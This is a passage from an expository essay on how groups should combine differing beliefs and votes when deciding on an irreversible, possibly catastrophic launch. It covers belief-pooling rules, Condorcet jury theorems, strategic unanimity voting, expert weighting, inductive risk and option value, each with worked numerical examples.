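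In Mudekereza's model, the planner can again combine beliefs if people have different values and their probability ranges overlap. The planner then gives more weight to people with narrower ranges. This is sensible only if the most certain people are also the best informed, which is hard to check before a first launch.

### Aversion to disagreement

The rules so far mostly deal with people who want different things. Bommier, Fabre and colleagues (2022), in *Disagreement Aversion*, consider a decision-maker whose experts all share the same goal and disagree only about the facts. They argue that unanimity can be spurious even then. In a talk on the paper, Bommier and colleagues use this example:

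| | Bad state | Neutral state | Good state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of the sure project | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Payoff of the unsure project | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Probability according to Expert 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Probability according to Expert 2 | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Both experts calculate that each project has an expected utility of 0.5, so the decision-maker should be indifferent between them under the unanimity principle. But one expert says that the unsure project carries no risk, while the other says that it has an equal chance of the best and worst results. A cautious decision-maker may suspect that each expert is half right, and that there could be a serious chance of the bad state and little chance of the good one. A decision-maker with disagreement aversion prefers options where the experts agree on the probability of each outcome, and so prefers the sure project.

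To value a project, the decision-maker asks each expert how likely it is to reach each level of payoff and gives more weight to the lower answer. Suppose the lower answer gets two-thirds of the weight. For the unsure project, the experts put the chance of a payoff of at least 0.5 at 100% and 50%, which combine to 67%. They put the chance of a payoff of 1 at 0% and 50%, which combine to 17%. The project is then worth 0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.17 = 0.42, compared with 0.5 for the sure project. With equal weights, both projects would be worth 0.5.

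Bommier and colleagues keep a weaker form of unanimity. The decision-maker should prefer one option to another if every expert thinks it is at least as likely to reach every level of payoff. They also show that a decision-maker who is more averse to disagreement among experts always chooses more cautiously, for example by making greater efforts to limit climate change. In more conventional models, which combine the experts' expected utilities, greater aversion to disagreement can lead to less cautious choices when no expert is plainly more optimistic than another.

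The model doesn't directly apply to Ann and Bob because they have different goals. But a planner who wanted the highest combined total for them would face no disagreement, and would choose sharing because it yields more whichever horse wins.

Disagreement aversion can reverse a close decision to launch. If four voters put the risk at 0.1% and a fifth puts it at 4%, the average is 0.88%, just below the original break-even probability of 1%. Counting the fifth voter twice raises the average to 1.4%, and the group waits. But this depends on everyone agreeing about what happens if the group waits. If they disagreed more about the dangers of delay than about the dangers of launching, the same aversion could favour a launch.

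### A contested launch

In the original five-voter example, A, B and C want to launch and D and E want to wait. A principle that begins "if everyone prefers" cannot settle this directly. The 2004 rule can do so indirectly, because it requires averaged beliefs, but it doesn't fix the weights. With a break-even probability of 1%, three simple pooling rules give these results:

| Pooling rule | Pooled risk | Expected utility of launching | Decision |
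|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 5.14% | −4.14 | wait |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 0.91% | 0.09 | launch |
| Worst case | 20% | −19 | wait |

Odds are the chance of failure divided by the chance of success, so a risk of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. To find the geometric mean, the group multiplies the five voters' odds, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability. Because this method responds to ratios, raising one voter's estimate from 0.1% to 1% counts for about as much as raising it from 1% to 9%, whereas under averaging the first change hardly matters.

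Averaging therefore gives most of the influence to pessimists. If one of twenty voters puts the risk at 20%, the average is at least 1%, even if the other nineteen are certain the launch is safe. If those nineteen put the risk at 0.1%, the average is 1.1% but the geometric pool is only 0.13%. Giving the pessimist so little influence could be a strength or a weakness of geometric pooling, depending on whether that voter is mistaken or is the only one who noticed a real problem.

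Geometric pooling has a more alarming weakness when estimates are very low. If one voter puts the risk at exactly zero, the pool is zero, even if everyone else is nearly certain of catastrophe. Banning exact zeros would not help much. If A lowered his estimate from 0.1% to one in a billion, the pool would fall from 0.91% to 0.06%. An estimate that extreme is hard to justify for anything new, but a voter who badly wanted a launch would have a strong incentive to report it. In the example of the two safeguards, zeros were useful because Ann and Bob had each made a discovery. Multiplying their probabilities would have correctly given a 100% risk, but the formula can't distinguish a discovery from overconfidence.

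The argument for geometric pooling is that it gives the same result whether people combine their beliefs before or after they see new evidence. Suppose one voter puts the risk at 1% and another at 20%, and a test then gives a warning that is ten times as likely if the launch is going to fail. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, raises their estimates to 9% and 71%, which average 40%. If they had averaged first, the warning would have raised their shared estimate from 10.5% to 54%. A group with a break-even probability of 50% would therefore launch if it averaged after the warning and wait if it averaged before. Geometric pooling gives 33% either way. Pivato and Tchouante count this dependence on timing among the objections to averaging, and they cite a later theorem in which the group's beliefs are a geometric average for this reason.

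Averaging, however, preserved Ann and Bob's agreement that the total risk was 8%, while geometric pooling did not. Each method has a sensible property that the other lacks, and in this example they lead to opposite decisions. The geometric result is also fragile, because if E's estimate of the risk rose from 20% to 29%, the geometric pool would pass 1% and the group would wait.

Worst-case pooling has its own theoretical support. *Preference Aggregation with a Robust Pareto Criterion* (Li 2022) starts from a set of reasonable beliefs and a unanimity principle meant to be robust to uncertainty about which of them is right. Li shows that this principle is enough to make the group judge each option by the belief that makes it look worst. With the five voters, the group would use E's 20%. It would still use 20% if E were one voter in a million, so most of the argument would be about whether E's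 belief was reasonable enough to include.

The worst-case rule doesn't always lead to caution. Suppose A also believes that waiting carries a 30% chance of a loss of 99, perhaps because the technology is needed to stop a pandemic. The worst case is then −29.7 for waiting and still −19 for launching, so the group would launch because of A's fear, even if the other four thought waiting was perfectly safe.

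A group that settles on averaging still has to choose the weights. If all five members count equally, D and E together have 40% of the total weight. If A, B and C have the same weight as one another, and so do D and E, the average falls below 1% only when D and E together have less than 6.25%. D and E may know so little that they deserve this, but the theorems give no grounds for thinking so. Gollier (2003) finds in *Who should we believe?* that when a group shares its risks efficiently, its collective belief leans towards those of its more risk-tolerant members. That makes sense for investors, because the risk-tolerant ones can take on more of the risk. In a launch that could kill everyone, they can't take on anyone else's share, so Gollier's result gives no reason to favour their beliefs.

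### Influence that follows successful forecasts

Another possibility is to let events decide the weights. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, consider a machine that acts for several people with different beliefs and values. They require that there never be another plan that all of these people would prefer, each judging by their own beliefs. This keeps the full unanimity principle, spurious cases included. The machine then has to maximise a weighted sum of the people's expected utilities, and the weights change as evidence comes in:

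new weight ∝ starting weight × probability the person had given to the evidence.

This happens because a person's expected utility weights each possible future by how likely that person thinks it is. People care most about what the machine does in the futures they expect, so they are all willing to trade influence in futures they consider unlikely for more influence in futures they consider likely. The people who expected the future that occurs then have the most say over what the machine does.

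Unlike the other rules, this one accepts Ann and Bob's bet. If they start with equal weights and the favourite wins, Ann's weight becomes 80% and Bob's 20%. Giving Ann the house is then worth 0.8 and sharing it is worth 0.6, so Ann gets the house. If the favourite loses, Bob gets it by the same calculation.

For a series of decisions, a rule that gives more influence to people who keep being right has some appeal. Financial markets work similarly, since traders with better forecasts gradually acquire more of the money. According to *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* (2019), one standard argument implies that prices eventually reflect only the most accurate trader's beliefs. If traders also learn from prices, the prices can become more accurate than any individual trader.

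But this takes time, and a launch may be the first real test of anyone's forecast. Until then, the voters have only their starting weights. If those are equal and everyone has the same values, maximising the sum of expected utilities is the same as averaging the voters' beliefs about the risk, so the five voters wait. If they launched anyway, a success would shift the weights only slightly, and after a failure there might be no later decisions in which to use them.

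Smaller, reversible trials could provide the test earlier. Suppose a group consists of just A and E, with equal starting weights. A gives each trial a 0.1% chance of going wrong, E gives it 20%, and neither changes their mind about the launch itself. After fourteen trials without trouble, E's weight would fall to about 4% and the weighted average risk to just under 1%, so the group would launch.

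This is reasonable if the trials resemble the launch. But if E thinks the danger appears only at full scale, E would also have predicted fourteen clean trials, and the weights would still be equal.

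## Theory of voting as evidence, and of deference to experts

The rules for combining beliefs take each voter's estimate as given and assign it a weight. But an estimate can also be evidence. If D puts the risk of a launch at 5% after reading a test report that only D has seen, D's estimate should change what A, B and C think, and perhaps how they vote. A group that treats opinions as evidence wants a rule that makes it likely to be right, which may not be the rule that treats all opinions equally.

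Epistemic democracy is the view that votes deserve respect partly because they tend to find the right answer, judged by a standard independent of the vote. Its main mathematical support comes from jury theorems, which Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, describe as the technical core of arguments for the wisdom of crowds. These theorems apply only if there is a right answer, so suppose for now that a launch is either safe or certain to end in catastrophe, that nobody knows which, and that all voters have the same gains and losses. The assumption of equal gains and losses matters because a vote to launch from someone with little to lose, like D in one version of the five-voter example, is poor evidence that the launch is safe.

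### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the first jury theorem in 1785. It assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half (competence), and that one voter being right doesn't make another more or less likely to be right (independence). The probability that the majority is right then rises toward certainty as the group grows.

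If three voters are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 21.6%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. With 21 voters this rises to 83%, and with 101 to 98%. Each vote is like a toss of a coin that slightly favours the truth, and the more tosses there are, the more likely the favoured side is to come up more than half the time.

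This result is remarkable because it holds even when ordinary voters know only a little. But it treats all mistakes as equally bad, which a group deciding whether to launch can't do.

### When one mistake is far worse than the other

Suppose the voters start from even odds that the launch is dangerous, each is right 60% of the time, and they share the usual break-even probability of 1%. Each vote of "safe" multiplies the odds that the launch is safe by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Each vote of "dangerous" divides them by 1.5. Opposite votes therefore cancel, leaving

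odds that the launch is safe = 1.5^(safe votes − dangerous votes).

To launch, the group needs odds of at least 99 to 1 that launching is safe. A margin of 11 votes gives 86 to 1 and a margin of 12 gives 130 to 1, so the group needs at least 12 more "safe" votes than "dangerous" ones. An odd number of voters can't split by exactly 12, so they need a margin of 13. That requires 17 "safe" votes among 21 voters (81%), or 57 among 101 (56%). An electorate of a million could launch with 500,006 votes in favour.

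List, in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, traces this formula to Condorcet. If the formula holds, it makes little sense to define a supermajority as a fixed share of the votes, as most rules do. A two-thirds majority leaves a 5.5% risk in a 21-member committee, where it takes 14 votes, but a risk below one in a million with 101 voters.

Few people would trust a majority of 500,006 in a million with an irreversible decision, and one good reason is that nobody knows how accurate the voters are. Romeijn and Atkinson, in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, treat accuracy as something to learn from the vote, and find that the size of the jury then matters as well as the margin. Suppose any accuracy between 50% and 100% is equally plausible beforehand. Votes of 17 to 4 and 57 to 44 both have a margin of 13, but the risk that the majority is wrong is about 0.2%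 in the first and about 10% in the second, because so close a result suggests that the voters are barely more accurate than chance. The larger group would need 63 votes to bring the risk below 1%.

Even with that repair, the required share falls towards one half in very large electorates, and is about 50.1% with a million voters. The independence assumption is a more serious problem.

### Errors that voters share

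Voters' errors can be correlated even when a secret ballot stops them from influencing one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists common evidence, a common language and set of concepts, and a hot room as other possible sources of correlation. If the only available safety study is wrong, it misleads everyone who relies on it.

Suppose that the public evidence about the launch is sound with probability 5/6 and misleading with probability 1/6. Each voter is right 65% of the time when the evidence is sound and 35% of the time when it is misleading, so on average a voter is still right 60% of the time, as before. But a very large electorate will now split about 65 to 35 in favour of whatever the evidence suggests, whether or not it is sound, so the majority is wrong one time in six. No result, even a unanimous one, can bring the risk below 1/6, so the group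 should never launch on the basis of a vote. For a vote to justify launching, the probability of misleading evidence would have to be below 1%.

Philosophers have tried to preserve Condorcet's conclusion by assuming only that votes are independent once common influences are held fixed. According to the encyclopedia's entry, this makes it harder to assume that voters are competent. People may be right more often than not across all questions, but they are usually wrong on questions where witnesses lie convincingly. A newer theorem allows for this by assuming only that voters meet helpful circumstances more often than equally unhelpful ones. Larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones under this assumption, but their reliability levels off at the probability that the circumstances are helpful plus half the probability that they are neutral.

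In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List 2004), the shared evidence limits how accurate a jury can be. Even someone who interpreted it perfectly could reach the wrong verdict, and adding jurors adds no new evidence. A group facing the first launch of its kind is in much the same position. Everyone can see that no comparable project has yet ended in disaster, but this is a single piece of evidence, even if it reassures a million people.

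Discussion spreads evidence and arguments, which makes voters better informed, but it also spreads mistakes. According to the encyclopedia, it usually helps. For a launch decision, that seems right when one member has noticed a danger that others could recognise if told, but less so when the group mostly hears from its most confident member.

### Strategic voting under unanimity

Requiring unanimity is an obvious way to guard against a wrong launch. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer 1998) shows that the same precaution can fail in a criminal trial because jurors think about when their votes matter.

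Suppose a launch goes ahead only if twelve safety assessors all approve it. Each assessor is right 90% of the time, starts from even odds that the launch is safe, and favors launching only if the probability of catastrophe is below 1%. One of them finds signs of danger. This assessor's vote matters only if the other eleven approve. If they are voting honestly, their approval means that eleven assessors found the launch safe and only one found it dangerous. The odds would then be billions to one that the launch is safe, so the assessor should approve it too. But if everyone reasons this way, everyone approves regardless of what they found, and approval carries no information.

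The stable outcome lies between honesty and automatic approval. An assessor who has found signs of danger approves anyway about 46% of the time, which makes the others' approval just informative enough to leave that assessor indifferent. The results are poor:

| Rule and behaviour | Safe launches approved | Dangerous launches approved |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, honest votes | 28% | 1 in a trillion |
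| Unanimity, strategic votes | 51% | 1 in 3,200 |
| Eight of twelve | 99.6% | 1 in 290,000 |

With eight votes required, nobody gains by voting against their own finding. An assessor who has found danger and whose vote is decisive knows of seven findings of "safe" and five of "dangerous", which is not quite enough evidence to justify launching. The eight-vote rule therefore makes both kinds of error less likely than unanimity does when assessors vote strategically. Feddersen and Pesendorfer also found that a larger jury can be more likely to convict an innocent defendant under unanimity, whereas under other rules both kinds of error become rare as the jury grows.

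Much depends on the assumptions that jurors all want the same thing, know how accurate everyone is, cannot talk to each other, and work out what a decisive vote would imply. Laboratory subjects often fail at the last step, many people simply want to vote for what they believe, and real juries talk. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds either communication or the possibility of a mistrial to the model, and finds conditions under which jurors vote honestly and unanimity does better than any other rule. A mistrial is a fair comparison for a group that can wait and vote again. But unanimity may also affect how much people say. Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that the unanimity rule didn't seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought.

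The model gives a reason not to require unanimity among assessors who share a goal and differ only in the evidence they have found. It has little bearing on groups whose members have different goals, where a member may want a veto for protection against the others rather than as a way to find the truth.

### Combining evidence instead of averaging it

Votes of "safe" or "dangerous" lose information, because an assessor who is 51% sure casts the same vote as one who is 99% sure. Ben-Yashar and Danziger (2014), in *When Is Voting Optimal?*, show that a group with shared goals should instead ask for probabilities and multiply the odds. Even with the best possible weights, voting does as well in general only if each person's probability can take at most two values.

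The multiplication needs some care, because everyone's estimate already includes whatever they all knew at the start. Suppose the risk of a launch is known to be 1% before anyone investigates. Two people then investigate separately, and each finds a warning that would raise the risk to 10% by itself. In odds, each warning moves the risk from 1/99 to 1/9, which is a factor of 11. The two together give

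1/99 × 11 × 11 = 121/99,

or a risk of 55%. An average of 10% and 10% is 10%. So is a geometric average. Any rule that stays within the range of its members' estimates will miss the point that two people have found two separate reasons for alarm. With a break-even probability of 20%, averaging would lead the group to launch something more likely than not to end in catastrophe.

Reassuring evidence compounds in the same way. If the risk starts at 10% and two independent tests would each lower it to 1%, together they lower it to 0.09%. But if the two people have read the same warning, the risk is 10%, and multiplying would count the warning twice. The group can't tell from the numbers alone which case it is in.

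To combine its evidence properly, a group needs to know where its members started and what they have since learned. The original five voters had risk beliefs of 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 5% and 20%. Suppose they began with a shared estimate and reached these figures through entirely separate evidence. If the shared estimate was 1%, the combined risk is 0.6%, and the group should launch. If it was 0.1%, then A and B have learned nothing, C, D and E have each found cause for concern, and the combined risk is 98.5%. If it was 10%, all but E have found reassurance, and the combined risk is less than one in a million.

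Mongin argues against averaging probabilities with an example about an urn in which 5% of the balls are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer then asks each of them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn was even. Someone who drew a white ball answers 5%, because the number is even only if the other person also drew one. If both answer 5%, the observer can work out that both drew white balls, so the number is certainly even, but averaging their answers still gives 5%.

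The two people can fix this by telling each other their answers. Each then makes the same inference as the observer and changes their answer to 100%. Mongin suspects that more complicated cases need many rounds of this, perhaps infinitely many. A committee would therefore do better to exchange reasons before pooling numbers, since a reason can often convey in one step what a series of revised estimates would convey slowly.

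People don't seem to combine evidence this way by instinct. In *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, Piccione and Rubinstein (2026) asked students in New York and East Anglia how likely a newborn is to have a rare genetic trait after testing positive on two independent tests. Of newborns who test positive on one test, 70% have the trait, and of those who test positive on the other, 20% do. If 1% of all newborns have the trait, the answer is 98%. Among 93 students who were told only that the trait was very rare, 3% gave an answer that could be right, and in two variants of the question 1% did. About 60% used a simple formula, such as averaging the two figures, multiplying them or taking the higher one. Only about a fifth gave an answer above 70%, although the second positive result should make the trait more likely. The students weren't paid for correct answers, and Piccione and Rubinstein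 don't claim to have measured how common each formula is in the population. But the right answer also surprised colleagues who worked with probabilities.

They also put such people on a jury that must be unanimous to convict. Suppose a large committee must likewise be unanimous to launch, and each member averages their own evidence with what they infer from the others' approval. Even if that approval makes the launch look perfectly safe, a member who needs to be 99% sure must be at least 98% sure from private evidence alone, since the average of 98% and 100% is 99%. In a large enough committee someone will be less sure than that, so the committee almost never launches. Averaging can make a group too cautious when it votes by unanimity, even though it can make a group reckless when it pools warnings.

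### How much weight an expert should get

The same arithmetic tells a group how much weight to give people of different ability. Someone who is right with probability p multiplies the odds by p/(1 − p) with each vote. Since multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, each vote should carry the weight

log[p/(1 − p)],

and the group should choose the side with the greater total. Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, show that this is the best rule if voters are independent, both answers are equally likely at the outset, and the only aim is to be right. When one error is worse, the weights stay the same and the group raises the total that a launch requires.

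An expert who is right 95% of the time has odds of 19 to 1 of being right, and a voter who is right 60% of the time has odds of 1.5 to 1. If independent voters of this kind all disagree with the expert, seven have combined odds of 17 to 1 and eight have 26 to 1, so it takes eight to outweigh the expert. A simple majority vote among about 65 such voters is as reliable as the expert alone.

But the expert's approval isn't enough to justify a launch either. If the odds were even beforehand, approval leaves a risk of 5%, five times the break-even probability. A second independent expert who agreed would lower the risk to 0.3%.

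Giving everyone an equal vote can waste expertise. A majority of three experts who are each right 90% of the time is right 97.2% of the time. If two voters who are right 60% of the time join them with equal votes, the figure falls to 94.3%. With the proper weights it would stay at 97.2%, since the newcomers could never overturn a majority of the experts. Voters may also make up for unequal expertise themselves. *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2007) describes a committee with two members who are right two-thirds of the time and one who is always right. If all three vote for what they think is right, the majority is right eight times in nine. If one of the weaker members always votes yes and the other always votes no, their votes cancel out and the committee is always right. It would also always be right if both abstained. In the model in *Aggregating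 Information by Voting*, less informed voters choose to abstain because they expect their peers to know better.

A single figure for accuracy can badly mislead when catastrophes are rare. Suppose an expert approves 99% of safe projects and half of dangerous ones. If 95% of projects are safe, this expert is right about 97% of the time. Yet the expert's approval only halves the odds of catastrophe, because dangerous projects often get approved too, while a rejection multiplies those odds by 50. Someone who approved every project would be right 95% of the time but should get no weight. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich's weights account for this by measuring accuracy separately for good and bad proposals.

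Dietrich extends the theory of optimal weights from votes to degrees of belief. People who are more certain then automatically count for more, so the group does not have to estimate anyone's accuracy. This assumes that their certainty is justified, and for a new technology, whether it is would be most of what the group would like to know.

### Experts on facts, citizens on values

Experts on failure rates have no special insight into how much a country should be willing to lose, so a natural compromise is for experts to settle the facts and citizens to settle the values. The philosopher Thomas Christiano defends a similar division of labour, in which citizens choose a society's aims while experts and officials work out how to pursue them. For a launch, experts would supply the risk belief and citizens would supply the break-even probability, and the group would launch if the risk belief was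 lower.

Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem implies that this procedure will sometimes override a unanimous preference unless one person supplies all the beliefs. That seems tolerable, since the unanimity may be spurious.

The political philosopher Jason Brennan would give competent people more than an advisory role. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he argues that people have a right not to be subject to high-stakes decisions made incompetently or in bad faith. He compares an ignorant electorate to a jury that ignored the evidence, whose verdict it would be unfair to enforce. He considers several forms of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, including extra votes for people who pass a test of political knowledge and a council of experts that could block laws but not make them.

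David Estlund accepts that some people know more about politics than others, but denies that this entitles them to rule. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his view, anyone who is to be excluded is owed reasons that leave no reasonable doubt, and nobody can establish competence to that standard. He also suspects that any educated elite might share biases from its class or background that cancel out the benefit of its education, even if no one can yet say what those biases are. His own defence of democracy requires only that it do better than chance, and better than other arrangements that all reasonable people could accept, and doesn't rely on Condorcet's theorem.

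Hélène Landemore, who is more optimistic about crowds, argues in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that including more people brings in more ways of looking at a problem, and that this variety can matter more to a group than the ability of its members. Variety helps most with dangers that someone outside the profession is likely to notice, such as those that arise from how people use a product. It helps much less when few people understand the data that would reveal the danger, or when no data would reveal it.

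Brennan's case seems strongest where decisions are frequent and their results are visible, because people can then show their competence through their record. A first irreversible launch has no such record to draw on, so it is hardest to show who is competent, and incompetence could also do the most harm. Estlund's objection therefore has more force here than it has against, for example, letting engineers decide how thick a bridge should be.

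### Recognising an expert

Citizens who are happy to defer to experts still have to decide which ones. In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested five kinds of evidence a layperson could use: how experts perform in argument, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

Track records would be the best of these if they existed. But as with A and E, a success is only weak evidence about whose estimate of a rare disaster was better. Laypeople can learn more from experts' predictions of frequent events, such as test results, though experts who predict those well may not be good at judging catastrophe.

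Agreement is easier to observe, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Goldman points out that if a guru's followers believe whatever the guru says, their agreement adds nothing to the guru's own word. The same problem arises, less severely, when experts learned from the same textbooks. If the two experts who brought the risk down to 0.3% had applied the same model, the risk would still be 5%, and the group should wait. If there is a 5% chance that an entire field has overlooked the danger, a group that starts at even odds cannot bring the risk much below 5%, however many experts from that field approve.

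Interests can also produce agreement. People who think a technology is too dangerous may never join the field that develops it, and those who do join often have careers or shares that depend on its launch. In the extreme case, somebody with a stake in the result controls the panel. In *When Consensus Acquits*, Dewan studies a Talmudic rule that required the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, to acquit a defendant whom all its judges voted to convict. He argues that the rule makes sense if someone may have captured the court, because a captured court delivers unanimous verdicts.

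Dewan's formula can give a higher risk when a panel approves a launch unanimously than when one expert dissents. With nine experts, each right 80% of the time, and a 5% chance that the developer controls all of them, starting from even odds, the risk is 0.006% if eight approve and 22% if all nine do. Nine honest experts would rarely all agree, even about a safe launch, so unanimity is much more likely to be a sign of capture than it first appears. A dissenter shows that the panel was free to disagree. A developer who understood this would arrange for one expert to dissent, and Dewan's argument relies on that costing more than buying simple agreement. The formula is also unsuitable where the evidence is so clear that honest experts would nearly always agree.

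### The argument from inductive risk

So far the experts have reported probabilities, but in practice people often ask them whether something is safe, and the answer depends on how much risk the expert finds acceptable. If the expert were D, who put the risk at 5% and had a break-even probability of 20%, D could sincerely call the launch safe. Citizens with a break-even probability of 1% who deferred to D on this supposedly factual question would launch at five times the risk they were willing to take.

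Philosophers call this the problem of inductive risk. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgements as part of their work, because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely and they must decide when it is strong enough. That decision depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. People rightly ask for more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

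Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and leave the decision to others. This is good advice for launches, and it would have exposed D's 5%. But Rudner had already answered that reporting a probability means accepting that the evidence supports that probability, which raises the same question again. Heather Douglas later gave examples, including research on whether dioxins cause cancer, in which pathologists who looked at the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed tumours. A scientist who fears missing a real danger will classify more of the borderline slides as tumours than one who fears needless regulation. These choices shape the data from which any probability is later calculated.

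The argument suggests that the division of labour between experts and citizens works less well as evidence gets scarcer, because experts then rely more on judgement. It doesn't show that scientific findings are merely opinions about values, since most slides aren't borderline and a good experiment can contradict its designer's hopes. When evidence is scarce, as it is for an unprecedented launch, experts can reduce the problem by reporting a range and showing how their figure changes under other reasonable assumptions. Citizens can ask for assessments from people with different fears, and they need expert help to set their break-even probability, which depends partly on facts.

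### When experts disagree

Experts may disagree because they have seen different evidence or interpret the same evidence differently. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people who start from the same probabilities, and update them rationally, can't knowingly continue to disagree. If experts have told each other everything and still differ, they either started from different probabilities or aren't updating rationally. Either way, no one should multiply their estimates as if they were separate pieces of evidence.

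Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo (2021), in *Bargaining over Treatment Choice under Disagreement*, use research on whether capital punishment deters murder to show how much assumptions can matter. Using similar data but different plausible statistical assumptions, researchers can conclude that each execution saves 20 lives or that it leads to 60 more deaths. More data of the same kind won't necessarily settle such a question, since nobody can observe what would have happened under the other policy.

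Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo consider experts who want the same outcome, disagree about the facts, and decide by bargaining. They use the Nash bargaining solution, a standard model in which the parties choose the option that maximises the product of their gains over the status quo, with each party's gain calculated from its own beliefs. If the only options are launching and waiting, and waiting is the status quo, any expert who puts the probability of catastrophe above the break-even level will refuse to launch, so the group waits.

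If all the experts expect some gain, the result is the same as if a planner had averaged their beliefs, weighting each expert in inverse proportion to the gain that expert expects. Suppose a successful launch brings a gain of 1 and a failed one a loss of 99. An expert who puts the risk of failure at 0.1% expects a gain of 0.9 from a launch, and one who puts it at 0.9% expects a gain of 0.1. The pessimist gets 90% of the weight because they have less to lose by refusing to agree. The planner's estimate of the risk is then 0.82%, compared with a simple average of 0.5%.

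Bargaining makes the group more cautious, which may be welcome before an irreversible step, but it also makes the group slow to respond to evidence. When new data arrive, the more sceptical experts change their minds least and have the most influence, so the decision changes less than it should. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo show that the experts can end up with a decision rule that is worse than some alternative whatever the truth turns out to be, so every expert would prefer the alternative. The experts could avoid this by agreeing beforehand what the group will do after each possible result. For a launch, they might agree before a safety trial which results would lead them to proceed and which would make them wait. Keeping such an agreement after a disappointing trial takes discipline, and for a new technology it may be impossible to list the possible results in advance.

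Citizens who have to act on divided expert advice can narrow down what they need to judge. Suppose two camps of experts have the same evidence, but one puts the risk at 0.1% and the other at 5%. In this case, citizens should average the two estimates, weighting each by the probability that the camp's assumptions are correct. The average reaches 1% when the pessimists' weight is about 18%. So citizens with a break-even probability of 1% don't have to decide which camp is right. They should wait unless they are more than about 82% confident in the optimists, and they can't rely on the optimists' own confidence to judge this.

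## Models of voting when one option cannot be undone

The five voters in the running example vote once, and waiting is worth nothing to them. In practice, a group that waits can usually vote again, often with better information. Economists have modelled choices that can be postponed in this way since the 1970s, first for a single decision-maker and later for electorates, whose members must also guess how everyone will vote next time.

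### Option value for one person

Someone who expects to learn more should be slower to take an irreversible step than a comparison of expected values would suggest. This idea goes back to two 1974 articles about the destruction of natural assets, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*.

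Voter C, for example, thinks a launch has a 0.5% chance of failing, and would gain 1 if it succeeds and lose 99 if it fails. Delaying the launch by a year would reduce the gain by a tenth, but a test during that year would show for certain whether the launch is safe.

| C's plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 0.995 × 1 − 0.005 × 99 | 0.50 |
| Never launch | | 0 |
| Wait a year, then launch without a test | 0.995 × 0.9 − 0.005 × 99 | 0.40 |
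| Wait for the test, launch only if it is clean | 0.995 × 0.9 | 0.90 |

C should wait for the test. The option value of 0.40 is the difference in value between the last plan and the best plan that ignores the test. Being able to wait for the test lowers C's break-even probability for an immediate launch from 1% to about 0.1%, so A and B, who put the risk at 0.1%, are almost indifferent between launching and waiting. C joins D and E, giving waiting the three-to-two majority that launching had before.

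The third row shows that delay is worthless if nobody learns anything from it. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, says that option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. Even with all three, option value may matter little. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests which found that option value mattered much less than putting the right ordinary value on the forest. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the general rule holds more widely than most economists recognise, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

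A person deciding alone is never worse off for having the option to wait, since they can ignore it, but a group can be, because next year's majority may want something different from this year's.

### Voting again and again

Moldovanu and Rosar (2021), in *Brexit*, model a large electorate that votes repeatedly on whether to wait (Remain), which is reversible, or launch (Leave), which is irreversible. Waiting gives everyone ½ per period. After a launch, each person gets 1 in a period when the new situation suits them and 0 when it doesn't. Support, the share of people whom the new situation would suit, changes at random from one period to the next, perhaps because of a recession or a refugee crisis. Everyone learns the level of support before voting. Someone whom a launch would suit in one period is no more likely than anyone else to be suited in the next.

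If a launch were reversible, simple majority rule would be ideal, because the group could launch whenever support was above half and go back when it fell. With an irreversible launch, a planner who wants the highest total payoff should launch only if support reaches a higher threshold, p\*. Let d be the weight that people put on the next period relative to the current one. The threshold satisfies

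p\* − ½ = d × the average of max(0, p\* − next period's support).

The left side is what launching at exactly the threshold would add in the current period, and the right side is what it would give up. If next period's support is below p\*, a planner who had waited would choose to wait again and would be better off by the size of the shortfall. If support is higher, the planner would launch then anyway, so having kept the choice open adds nothing.

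Suppose support is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The average shortfall is then p\*²/2, and solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

p\* = (1 − √(1 − d)) / d.

| Weight on the next period (d) | Threshold for a launch | Average number of votes until a launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 76% | 4.2 |
| 0.99 | 91% | 11 |

Voters don't apply this threshold by themselves. Anyone a launch would suit gains ½ immediately, which in this case always outweighs what they personally expect to lose by giving up the option. So people vote according to their current interests, and a simple majority launches the first time support passes 50%. Requiring a share of p\* to approve a launch corrects this mistake exactly.

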